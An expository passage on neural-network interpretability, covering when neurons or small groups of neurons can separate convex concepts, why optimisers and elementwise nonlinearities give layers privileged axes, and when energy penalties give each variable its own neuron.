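For each of several distinct concepts to have its own separating neuron, there must be at least as many neurons as concepts, because one activation region cannot equal two different sets. Each concept must also satisfy the hull condition against all the rest of the data, which is a stronger requirement than having a flat boundary between every two concepts. For example, a flat boundary can separate the central disc from any one of its four neighbours, but no single flat boundary can separate it from all four.

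If, for every ordered pair of concepts, one neuron can separate the first from the second, then a unit made up of these neurons can separate each concept from all the others. This takes at most n(n − 1) neurons for n concepts, or 20 for the five discs. Six are enough for the discs, with one for each outer disc and two for the central one.

Units can share members, so a small number of neurons can form many of them. If every concept has a different unit with at most k members, d neurons can serve no more than

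(d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k)

concepts. With 100 neurons taken at most two at a time, this gives 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 candidate units. In the other direction, a million concepts need a million neurons at one neuron each, at least 1,414 neurons if units may have two members, and at least 182 if they may have three.

These numbers are upper limits on what neurons can separate, because the formula counts combinations and ignores the shapes of their regions. Suppose that all the activation vectors lie on a line. Each neuron then picks out the points on one side of a cutoff. Two neurons that face the same way overlap in the smaller of their two regions, which one of them already picks out alone. Only pairs that face each other can produce a new region, the interval between their cutoffs. With 50 neurons facing each way, there are at most 2,500 intervals and 100 single-neuron regions,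 so the 5,050 combinations yield at most 2,600 different regions.

When k yes-or-no attributes can occur in any combination, they also need at least k dimensions if each is to have its own flat boundary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives this limit by counting the regions that flat boundaries can cut a space into. For example, three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions. Three attributes, such as striped, large and outdoors, have eight combinations, so three neurons cannot classify them all correctly in two dimensions. The limit does not apply to concepts that exclude one another. A hundred small clusters arranged in a circle can each have a separating neuron in the plane, because one line can cut off any cluster from the others.

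### Matching a shape in empty space

Approximating a concept is harder than separating it because the region must also match the concept where there are no data. If there were no data in the middle of the ring, a unit that covered the whole filled circle would separate the ring perfectly but wrongly include the hole. Zhang and colleagues prove that units can approximate a concept to any desired accuracy exactly when the concept is convex, ignoring any part with zero weight. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every overlap of half-spaces is convex, and a sequence of convex regions cannot converge to a non-convex shape. Conversely, enough flat boundaries can enclose any convex shape as tightly as desired.

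A round shape needs many flat boundaries. If m equally spaced lines touch a circle, they form a polygon whose area exceeds the circle's by 27 per cent for four lines, 5.5 per cent for eight and 1.3 per cent for sixteen. Doubling the number of lines thus cuts the excess by a factor of about four. In r dimensions, m evenly spread boundaries have neighbours at an angle of roughly m^(−1/(r−1)), and the corners stick out by an amount that grows with the square of this angle. For a convex shape K with a smooth, everywhere curved surface, Zhang and colleagues obtain the bound

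approximation error ≤ (disagreement between C and K) + A·m^(−2/(r−1)),

where r is at least 2, m is large enough, and A is a constant that depends on K and on the weighting. If C itself has such a shape, one can take K = C, and the first term disappears. If C isn't convex, a remainder stays however many neurons one adds.

Halving the second term takes 2^((r−1)/2) times as many neurons, which is twice as many in three dimensions, 16 times as many in nine and 256 times as many in seventeen. Here r is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the concept, which can be far smaller than the dimension of the layer. The formula is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a match in high dimensions must be poor.

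To check the rate, Zhang and colleagues built regions directly from up to 1,024 half-spaces around artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. The error fell at least as fast as the bound, and more slowly in higher dimensions. The error of the best units from trained SAEs also fell quickly, then levelled off. On a second dataset, whose concepts partly overlapped, the trained units came close to the remainder for non-convex shapes but did worse than the directly built regions.

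### An experiment in two dimensions

Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on two-dimensional data with eight separate clusters, each representing a concept and containing 10,000 evenly spread points. One concept lay at the edge, where a single half-space could separate it, while another was surrounded by neighbours, like the central disc. For each unit size, they measured how well the best unit matched the concept on test points.

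In a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 9, the best single feature for the surrounded concept had an F1 of 0.405, while a unit of seven features reached 0.887. The theorems predict this pattern, since each feature was too broad alone but excluded different neighbours. The match was still imperfect, although a perfect unit exists for such a shape.

A single feature can separate the concept at the edge, and in some of the SAEs one did, with an F1 of 1. But in the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 9, the best single feature reached only 0.475, and it took three features to reach 0.996. So a concept may need several neurons because of its shape or because of the neurons that training happened to produce. Telling which requires testing the activation vectors for a separating boundary.

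These scores are the best from ten training runs with different random starting points. This is a fair test of what units can achieve, but a typical run may do worse. Adding members to a unit does not always help. Each new member can only shrink the unit's region, which may remove false alarms but can also remove examples of the concept.

One experiment tested approximate separation on a dataset of twelve partly overlapping clusters, with extra points from the empty areas between the concepts. For a concept that overlapped one other, F1 rose from 0.710 with one ReLU feature to 0.928 with four. For a concept that overlapped three others, it rose from 0.283 with one feature to 0.626 with five, so heavy overlap remained a problem even with several features.

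### Why a perfect match on the data can mean nothing

In high dimensions, a separating neuron exists for almost any concept one could invent, provided the dataset is small enough. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted the possibilities in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let L(p, N) be the number of ways to label p points "yes" or "no" such that a flat boundary through the origin of an N-dimensional space separates the two groups. Now add one point. Each of the old labellings continues with at least one label for the new point. It continues with both if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for L(p, N − 1) labellings. Hence

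L(p + 1, N) = L(p, N) + L(p, N − 1),

and repeated use of this rule gives

L(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A neuron with a bias fits the formula if we add an extra entry of 1 to every activation vector and treat the bias as the weight on that entry. N is then one more than the original number of dimensions.

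For four points in the plane, N is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

According to the formula, all 2⁷⁶⁹ labellings of 769 points are separable in 768 dimensions, a common vector length in smaller transformers. Someone could label 769 photographs "tiger" or "not tiger" by coin toss and still find weights and a bias that separate the two groups perfectly. At 1,400 points, 99.99 per cent of labellings are still separable. At 1,538 points, exactly half are, and at 1,700, only about 4 in 100,000. Separation on the points used for fitting is therefore evidence for a concept only if there are clearly more than 1,538 of them. Testing on held-out data avoids this problem, because a neuron fitted to coin-toss labels would do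 no better than chance there.

Rare concepts need even more caution, because Cover's count is about typical labellings, in which about half of the points are a "yes". *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) considers boundaries that cut off one point from all the others. If the points are random and their distribution is regular enough, such a boundary should exist for every point of even a very large set in high dimensions. For example, if the entries of each vector are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then in 768 dimensions a vector's dot product with itself is about 768, while its dot product with any other vector is typically within about 28 of zero. If a neuron uses the first vector as its weights and has a cutoff of 384, another vector would activate it only if their dot product were nearly 14 standard deviations above zero. A neuron that is active on one photograph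 out of a million may therefore reflect only the high number of dimensions.

Suppose each point has a boundary that cuts it off from all the others. Then no point lies in the convex hull of the rest, so by the unit theorem every labelling has a finite unit that separates it, however many points there are. Points on a sphere always have this property, so a unit could separate even the ring if we wrapped the plane around a sphere. The unit may need nearly as many members as there are points to exclude, so its size matters as well as its score.

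Real activation vectors are not random points in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to data that lie on low-dimensional surfaces. Such data are usually not in general position, so fewer labellings are separable. For example, if three of four points in the plane lie on one line, only 12 labellings are separable instead of 14. Cover's halfway point for N dimensions is 2N points. The paper replaces N with the number of dimensions the data span, or the smallest such number if the data consist of several pieces. If vectors from a 768-dimensional layer all lay in 50-dimensional subspaces, the halfway point for boundaries through the origin would be 100 vectors. However, a curved surface can span many more dimensions than its own, which makes arbitrary labels easier to separate again. Perfect separation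 of 769 real vectors may therefore be less trivial than Cover's number suggests, but how much less depends on the shape of the data.

Some evidence suggests that flat boundaries fit many ordinary concepts in the embeddings of language models. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* used a training set to estimate a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space, for each of many attributes in domains such as animals, plants and food. It reports clear margins between the scores of things that have an attribute and the scores of things that don't.

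### Gated neurons

The theorems don't cover the gated MLP neurons of most current language models. Gerstner and Schütze studied twelve models with such neurons, including members of the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). In most of them, a neuron's activation is

SiLU(g) × s,

where g and s are two weighted sums of the same inputs. If g is large and positive but s is large and negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

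One gated neuron can separate the central disc, which no ReLU neuron can do, if we call it active when its activation is positive. Let g = 1 − x − y and s = 1 + x + y. These add up to 2, so they can't both be negative, and the activation is positive exactly where both are positive. This is the same region where the two-neuron unit is active. At the centre of the right-hand disc, g is −1 and s is 3, which gives an activation of −0.81. The activation at the centre of the left-hand disc is −2.86. The example needs biases, which some gated models lack.

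Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two reading directions are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, which they call "double checking". Such a neuron resembles a unit of two, since a strong positive activation requires both readings to agree. But the convexity arguments do not hold for gated neurons or Top-K SAE features, because their activation regions need not be convex.

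### A separating direction need not be an axis

The one-neuron theorem lets us choose the weights, but a layer's axes are fixed. In the plane of the five discs, the first axis separates the right-hand disc with a cutoff of 1. If we rotate all five discs by 45 degrees about the origin, this disc moves to (1.41, 1.41), and the other outer discs move to (−1.41, 1.41), (−1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, −1.41). The disc now covers the same range on the first axis, 0.91 to 1.91, as the disc directly below it. On the second axis, it shares that range with the disc to its left. Neither axis alone can now separate it, but the direction (0.71, 0.71) can, with the same cutoff of 1.

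The theorem's condition holds in both positions, so a probe that finds the slanted direction shows only that the concept is separable. Checking whether a single neuron in the layer separates it requires looking at the concept's range on each axis.

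## Why a layer's axes can differ from other directions

Rotating the five discs by 45 degrees left them just as separable, but the direction separating them no longer lay along an axis. A network with different weights can produce the rotated vectors. Whether a network is more likely to learn one arrangement than the other depends on what its layers do with the vectors and how training changes the weights. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from rotated axes.

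### The symmetry argument

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network of two layers and no nonlinearity. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into an activation vector, and a matrix W₂ turns that vector into the output. For any rotation R,

(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The network on the left has rotated activation vectors but gives the same output for every input. In the striping example, the activation vector (3, 1) and the weights (1, −1) give a striping value of 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, 0), and the weighted sum is still 2. Striping can now be read from neuron 1 alone, although it required both neurons before the rotation. We therefore can't tell from the network's outputs whether striping has its own neuron.

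To conclude that the axes of a space are arbitrary in trained networks, we need these premises:

- Everything that writes to the space does so linearly.
- Everything that reads from the space does so linearly.
- Training treats rotated versions of a network alike. The random starting weights favour no rotation, and if we rotate the weights, each update rotates with them.

If a network reads from and writes to a layer only through linear maps, rotating the layer's activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If training is also equally likely to produce any of these rotated versions, a concept's direction is no more likely to fall near an axis than near any other direction.

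### How ReLU breaks the symmetry

ReLU does not read linearly. Here is what happens to the vector (1, −1) when we apply ReLU and the 45-degree rotation in either order:

| Order | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

ReLU sets the second coordinate to zero in the first row and changes nothing in the second. The results have lengths 1 and 1.41, so no rotation can turn one into the other, and counter-rotating the next layer's weights no longer restores the output. Some changes that don't mix neurons still preserve the output. We can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input and halve its outgoing weights, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z).

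Brown and colleagues tested whether later layers could adapt to a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights, and it rose more in later layers.

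This shows that a learned solution depends on its axes, but it doesn't show that only one set of axes would work. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and matched their neurons one to one as well as possible. The correlation between matched neurons was far below 1, and it hardly changed even when they made the networks 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

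An elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes a layer's axes from other directions, but that alone does not make them meaningful. ReLU distinguishes the axes of an untrained layer just as much as those of a trained one, although the untrained neurons compute random mixtures of their inputs. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two further claims, that the same axes recur in different systems and that axes match interpretable features. They report small but consistent effects of both kinds in language models. The features that training aligns with the axes also depend on other constraints, such as a penalty on activity or a requirement that activations be nonnegative.

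In a transformer, the symmetry argument explains why the axes of the MLP activations are special. It also applies to gated MLPs, because they multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate. But attention and MLP blocks read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so we would expect the stream's axes to be arbitrary.

### Outliers in the residual stream

A layer's axes aren't arbitrary in practice. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. If a feature pointed in a random direction in a space with d dimensions, each coordinate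 would carry only about 1/√d of its length, or 3 per cent in this model.

Kurtosis can test for a privileged basis without relying on a cutoff. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single non-zero entry out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's activation vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis far above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features may happen to have normally distributed values.

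The outliers appear even without LayerNorm, which was an obvious possible cause. Before each block reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that only divides by the root mean square and multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so it treats all directions alike. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

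Rotating the modified model's weights after training barely changed its loss. This is evidence against another possible cause of the outliers, the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which can lose small numbers when it adds them to large ones. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the blocks used, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need these outliers. They seem to arise when many blocks use the same coordinates.

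### Adam's steps depend on the axes

That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's step separately:

stepᵢ = mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε),

where mᵢ is a running average of the gradient for weight i, vᵢ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after a correction for the short history, mᵢ is the gradient itself and √vᵢ is its size. Every weight then moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

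Suppose the gradient for two weights that read the residual stream is (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate and sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). In the twin network, rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again (1, 1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, this step is (1.41, 0). Adam therefore moves two equivalent networks in different directions, whereas SGD would move both along (3, 1). Adam violates the premise about training even though every read and write is linear.

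Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the suspected cause by ruling out others, and did not claim proof. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which treats all rotations alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

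Since only the optimiser and the number of steps differed, this is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this model. Caples and Neuhaus do not settle how the uneven steps lead features to line up with the axes. Kurtosis also can't show what a coordinate represents, because a coordinate that was huge on every token would raise it without distinguishing one text from another.

The explanation may not fully apply to some recent models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used the optimiser Muon for pretraining, and according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon. Muon takes the whole matrix of averaged gradients and makes its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) nearly equal. If we rotate the residual stream, this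 update rotates with it. But developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so they could introduce a preference for the axes.

### Activation functions without preferred axes

If an elementwise function gives the axes their special role, a function that treats all directions alike should remove it. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared two versions of tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The standard version acts on each coordinate. The isotropic version acts on the length of the vector and leaves its direction alone:

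isotropic tanh(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖.

Standard tanh turns (2, 1) into (0.96, 0.76), which rotates the vector towards the diagonal. The isotropic version gives (0.87, 0.44), which still points along (2, 1). The two functions give the same result for any vector that lies along an axis.

Bird trained small autoencoders on CIFAR images. These networks pass an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. A typical comparison used five networks per activation function, each with 18 neurons in the narrow layer. Apart from the activation function, the network treated all directions alike. Bird avoided classifiers because their outputs have one axis per class, which could also create preferred axes. The layer under study came before the first activation function, so tanh could affect its vectors only through training.

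For every pair of axes, Bird took the activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane containing both axes, projected them onto that plane, and overlaid all the planes in a density plot. With standard tanh, the vectors gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, they usually spread smoothly in all directions, though deeper networks formed some clusters, generally not along the axes. The contrast also appeared with Leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and in layers of 24 and 32 neurons. In some standard-tanh networks with only 12 neurons, the vectors seemed to lie away from the axes instead.

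These results suggest that an elementwise function can be enough to produce discrete clusters whose layout follows the axes, but they don't show that each cluster gets its own neuron. A cluster along a diagonal involves at least two neurons equally, so the axes can shape a layer's geometry even when no single neuron corresponds to a cluster.

The evidence is visual, and Bird gives no statistical test of the difference. The plots also exaggerate density along the axes, because each axis belongs to many of the overlaid planes. Random data with no preferred direction also produced faint spots there, though much weaker than the beams. Bird reports that the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 as the standard networks trained, and concludes that a great majority of the vectors lined up with the structure. But with 18 neurons, a vector along one axis lies in 17 planes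 and can be counted 17 times, so fewer than a quarter of the images could have produced all 200,000 points. It is still an open question whether the effect is as strong in a large classifier or a language model, where many other factors influence the axes.

### When two networks must share their axes

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask when two networks that solve the same task must have matching axes. The name comes from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. They compare the weighted sums that a layer computes just before its nonlinearity. For ReLU networks A and B, the main definitions are:

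- Weak alignment: a linear map plus a constant turns A's vector into B's vector for every input, without merging vectors that differ.
- Strong alignment: each coordinate of A equals its own coordinate of B, up to a non-zero factor, once that map has put the two in the same terms.
- Used axis: the data fall on both sides of the neuron's boundary, where its weighted sum is zero, and the next layer gives the neuron a non-zero weight.

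The theorem applies when two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers and no two used neurons in a network have the same boundary. Every used axis in the first of these layers then has its own matching axis in the other network, even though weak alignment ignores rotations.

The proof uses the bend in ReLU, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer of network A computes the sums z₁ and z₂, and the next layer computes ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). The next layer's values bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. Let B's vectors be A's rotated by 45 degrees. B's sums are zero along the lines z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂, so its next layer can bend only there. At the point (0, 1), A's next layer bends and B's does not. A linear map plus a constant cannot create a bend, and it cannot remove one if it maps different vectors to different outputs. The next layers are therefore not weakly aligned.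 For both layers to be weakly aligned, B must have a boundary wherever A has a used one, and two weighted sums that are zero on the same flat boundary must be proportional.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a layer by m, the fewest used axes with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss. If A's layer has d neurons, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of its axes have a match. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is 60 per cent for a task that needs 600 used axes, but only 0.6 per cent for a task that needs six.

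The assumptions are strong, since two separately trained networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned at even one layer. Image classifiers trained from different random starts come fairly close just before each nonlinearity, but differ more just after it. A softer version of the theorem allows for such errors, but its guarantee weakens as the errors grow, at a rate that depends on constants Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated. They also have not measured m. They argue that m/d is often moderate or high in real networks, partly because larger language models keep improving, and suggest estimating it by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks.

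Another of their theorems drops the requirement that two successive layers be aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned. The theorem assumes that the layers have no redundant neurons and that the weights lie outside an exceptional set, which random weights would almost never fall in. But trained weights are not random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training satisfies either condition.

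The poor match that Brown and colleagues found between separately trained networks suggests that real networks can be far from these conditions. Even a perfect match would not mean that the axes are interpretable. An image classifier matches an exact copy of itself perfectly, even if some of its neurons respond to both cats and cars.

For transformers, the theory agrees with the symmetry argument. Under similar conditions, the used axes of the MLP activations must match between two networks, but those of the residual stream need not. If we rotate the residual stream throughout a suitably idealised transformer and adjust the weights to compensate, the two versions are perfectly weakly aligned at every layer, yet in general none of their residual coordinates match. Yamins and Nayebi think an earlier comparison of vision transformers found little evidence of shared axes because it used the residual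 stream. The theorem concerns what the task forces two solutions to share, so the Adam optimiser could still make some residual axes stand out.

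## When training gives a variable its own neuron

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue that a neuron might follow a single variable, such as the amount of striping in a picture, because a neuron that mixes two variables uses more energy. Their theory's constraints come from the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and both activity and strong connections use energy. In an artificial network, ReLU prevents negative activations, and the training loss can include penalties on activations and weights. If later layers must still be able to read every variable as a weighted sum of activations, the code that uses the least energy represents at most one variable in each neuron.

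### What mixing costs

Let e₁ and e₂ be two independent variables, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. A neuron that mixes them has the activation

z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + b.

Because the variables are independent, both terms can reach their lowest values in the same input. The activation stays non-negative only if the bias b is at least a(|w₁| + |w₂|). Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the mean squared activation, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. With the smallest possible bias, the mixed neuron costs

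σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + a²(|w₁| + |w₂|)².

Two separate neurons with the same weights need biases of only a|w₁| and a|w₂|, so together they cost

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + a²(w₁² + w₂²).

The mixed neuron therefore costs 2a²|w₁||w₂| more, and the extra cost disappears only if one of the weights is zero.

One mixed neuron can't convey both variables, so a fair comparison needs two of them. Suppose both variables are uniform between −1 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/3. Two separate neurons with weights of 1 have a total activation penalty of 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives neurons that carry (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Each needs a bias of √2 instead of 1, which raises the total to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67. The rotation changes neither the distances between activation vectors nor the size of the weights needed to read the variables, so the whole difference comes from the biases.

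The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues extends this calculation to any number of variables and neurons, with the total variance of the activations held fixed so that the network can't save energy by switching everything off. In their second theorem, the layer receives only mixtures of the variables and has to rebuild those mixtures exactly. Here the size of the readout weights is fixed instead of the variance, because otherwise the network could halve every activation, double the readout weights and cut its energy to a quarter. The theorem also requires the variables to enter the data along orthogonal directions with equal strength. Under these conditions, the linear code that uses the least energy still has one variable per neuron.

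### The range condition

The derivation used independence only to show that both variables can take their lowest values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out what the data must satisfy when the variables are not independent. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The dataset is finite, and the layer has more neurons than there are variables.
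- The activations z are a linear function of the variables s plus a constant, and are never negative.
- A linear readout plus a constant recovers every variable exactly.
- The network minimises the mean of ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of all squared input and readout weights.

Subtract its mean from each variable, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Call the result s̄ⱼ. In the cheapest code, every neuron depends on at most one variable exactly when

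(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ·mean(s̄ⱼs̄ₖ) > Σ wⱼ²(min s̄ⱼ)²

for every list of weights w that mixes two or more variables. The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. The left side is the energy of a mixed neuron and the right side that of the separate neurons that could replace it, after subtracting the variance terms they have in common.

The condition depends on the correlations between the variables and on the lowest values that mixtures of them reach, but not on the strength of the weight penalty, λ. If every pair of variables takes all four combinations of its extreme values somewhere in the data, separate neurons are optimal however strongly the variables are correlated. A plot of two such variables against each other has points at all four corners of a rectangle.

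### Two yes-or-no variables

Suppose a layer has to represent whether a photograph shows fur and whether it shows wheels, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A fur neuron and a wheels neuron can copy these values. A mixed neuron with a weight of −1 on each variable needs a bias of 2 if some photographs show both, such as a dog in a car, but only 1 if none do.

| Photograph | Fur neuron | Wheels neuron | Mixed neuron, all four kinds present | Mixed neuron, "both" missing |
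|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fur only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, the two separate neurons each have a mean squared activation of 0.5, for a total of 1. The mixed neuron's is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, and changing the sign of either weight doesn't lower it. If the photographs with both are missing and the other three kinds are equally common, the total is 0.67 for the separate neurons and 0.33 for the mixed neuron.

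The mixed neuron can't replace the other two, because it gives the same value for fur alone as for wheels alone. But the cheapest code does include some of it. Let the fur and wheels neurons have weights of √(1 − q), and add a third neuron with a weight of −√q on each variable, so that the squared weights on each variable still add up to 1. Then

activity = 2/3 − q/3, and squared readout weights = 2/(1 − q²).

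At q = 0.1, activity falls from 0.667 to 0.633, while the squared readout weights rise from 2 to 2.02. The drop in activity is proportional to q and the rise in squared weights is roughly proportional to q², so a small enough q lowers the total loss whatever the value of λ.

Dorrell and colleagues also turn their condition into a geometric test. The means, correlations and lowest values of the variables define an ellipse, and separate neurons are optimal exactly when the convex hull of the centred data contains this ellipse. With all four kinds of photograph, the data are the corners of a square and the ellipse is the largest circle that fits inside. Without the fourth corner, the hull is a triangle and the ellipse collapses to a line segment that extends outside the triangle.

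### What the condition implies for correlated concepts

Two concepts can be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, and a small minority of the data can decide whether they do. Suppose 45 per cent of photographs show a tiger in grass, 45 per cent show neither, 5 per cent show grass alone and 5 per cent show a tiger alone. Separate neurons for tiger and grass have a total penalty of 1. The mixed neuron with the lowest penalty, among those with weights of equal size, is grass minus tiger plus 1, and its penalty is 1.1. If the photographs of tigers alone are replaced by photographs with neither, the mixed neuron no longer needs a bias, and its penalty drops to 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the separate neurons.

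This sensitivity depends on requiring perfect readout. Dorrell and colleagues trained a code on the four corners of a square, one of which made up 1 per cent of the data. The variables stayed in separate neurons when the penalty on reconstruction errors was high, but with a lower penalty the network made errors on the rare corner and mixed the variables. A few photographs of tigers on concrete may therefore be too few to give "tiger" its own neuron if mistakes on them barely increase the training loss.

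When one concept includes another, one corner of their joint range is always missing. Every tiger is an animal, so no photograph shows a tiger without an animal. If animals appear in 20 per cent of photographs and tigers in 5 per cent, an animal neuron and a tiger neuron have a combined penalty of 0.25, while a neuron for "animal minus tiger" has a penalty of 0.15. The condition therefore favours some mixing of the two variables. Someone inspecting the mixed neuron might still call it monosemantic, since it responds to animals other than tigers.

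Training favors separate neurons for concepts that exclude each other if the concepts are rare. Suppose fur and wheels never occur together and each appears in a share p of photographs. The penalty is 2p for separate neurons and 1 − 2p for a mixed neuron that responds when neither is present, so mixing lowers the penalty only if p is above a quarter. Whittington and colleagues prove a related result for data in which every input belongs to exactly one of several equally common categories. Under similar assumptions about the readout, if the layer has to make all the categories linearly readable, no neuron in the code with the lowest penalty responds to more than one category.

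A neuron can also look mixed because a correlated variable is missing from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded the position of one object. When they analysed the same neurons using only two of the objects, the neurons that encoded the third appeared to respond to the other two.

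### Experiments on small networks

Whittington and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on six independent variables. Its inputs were a rotated mixture of the variables, and its targets were a second mixture. With non-negative activations and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons divided into groups that each followed one variable. Removing any one of the three constraints produced neurons that mixed variables. They used the Adam optimiser throughout, so its bias towards axes can't explain the difference. A penalty that favours sparse activity did not separate the variables, but it did separate mutually exclusive categories.

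They then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers. When the inputs were a linear mixture of the variables, neurons in every layer specialised in single variables. When each input was cubed, only the later layers separated the variables. This fits the theory, since the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, while earlier layers still have to undo the cubing.

To separate the effects of range and independence, Dorrell and colleagues changed the data in ways that made the variables equally dependent but affected the corners differently. In one task, a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received a nine-by-nine image with a single lit pixel. It had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions the pixel occupied within that region. The researchers scored each neuron by how much information it carried about one variable, given the other.

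When the training data included every combination of the variables' values, each neuron specialised in one variable. The neurons still specialised when a single combination was removed from one corner, but they mixed variables when more were removed. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or showing some combinations more often, had much less effect, even when it made the variables just as statistically dependent. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder with three variables and in an image model trained on 12,288 pictures that varied in six known ways. The image model is a looser test because it restricted each neuron to ten possible values instead of forbidding negative values.

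For networks that produce waves over time, the theory predicts that whether two waves share neurons depends on the ratio of their frequencies. If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, neurons should mix the waves. For example, cos(2t) is at +1 whenever cos(t) is at −1, so the two never reach their lowest values together. If the ratio is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values and should get separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues proved both results for linear recurrent networks under a strong weight penalty, and found the same behaviour in trained networks, including ones with ReLU.

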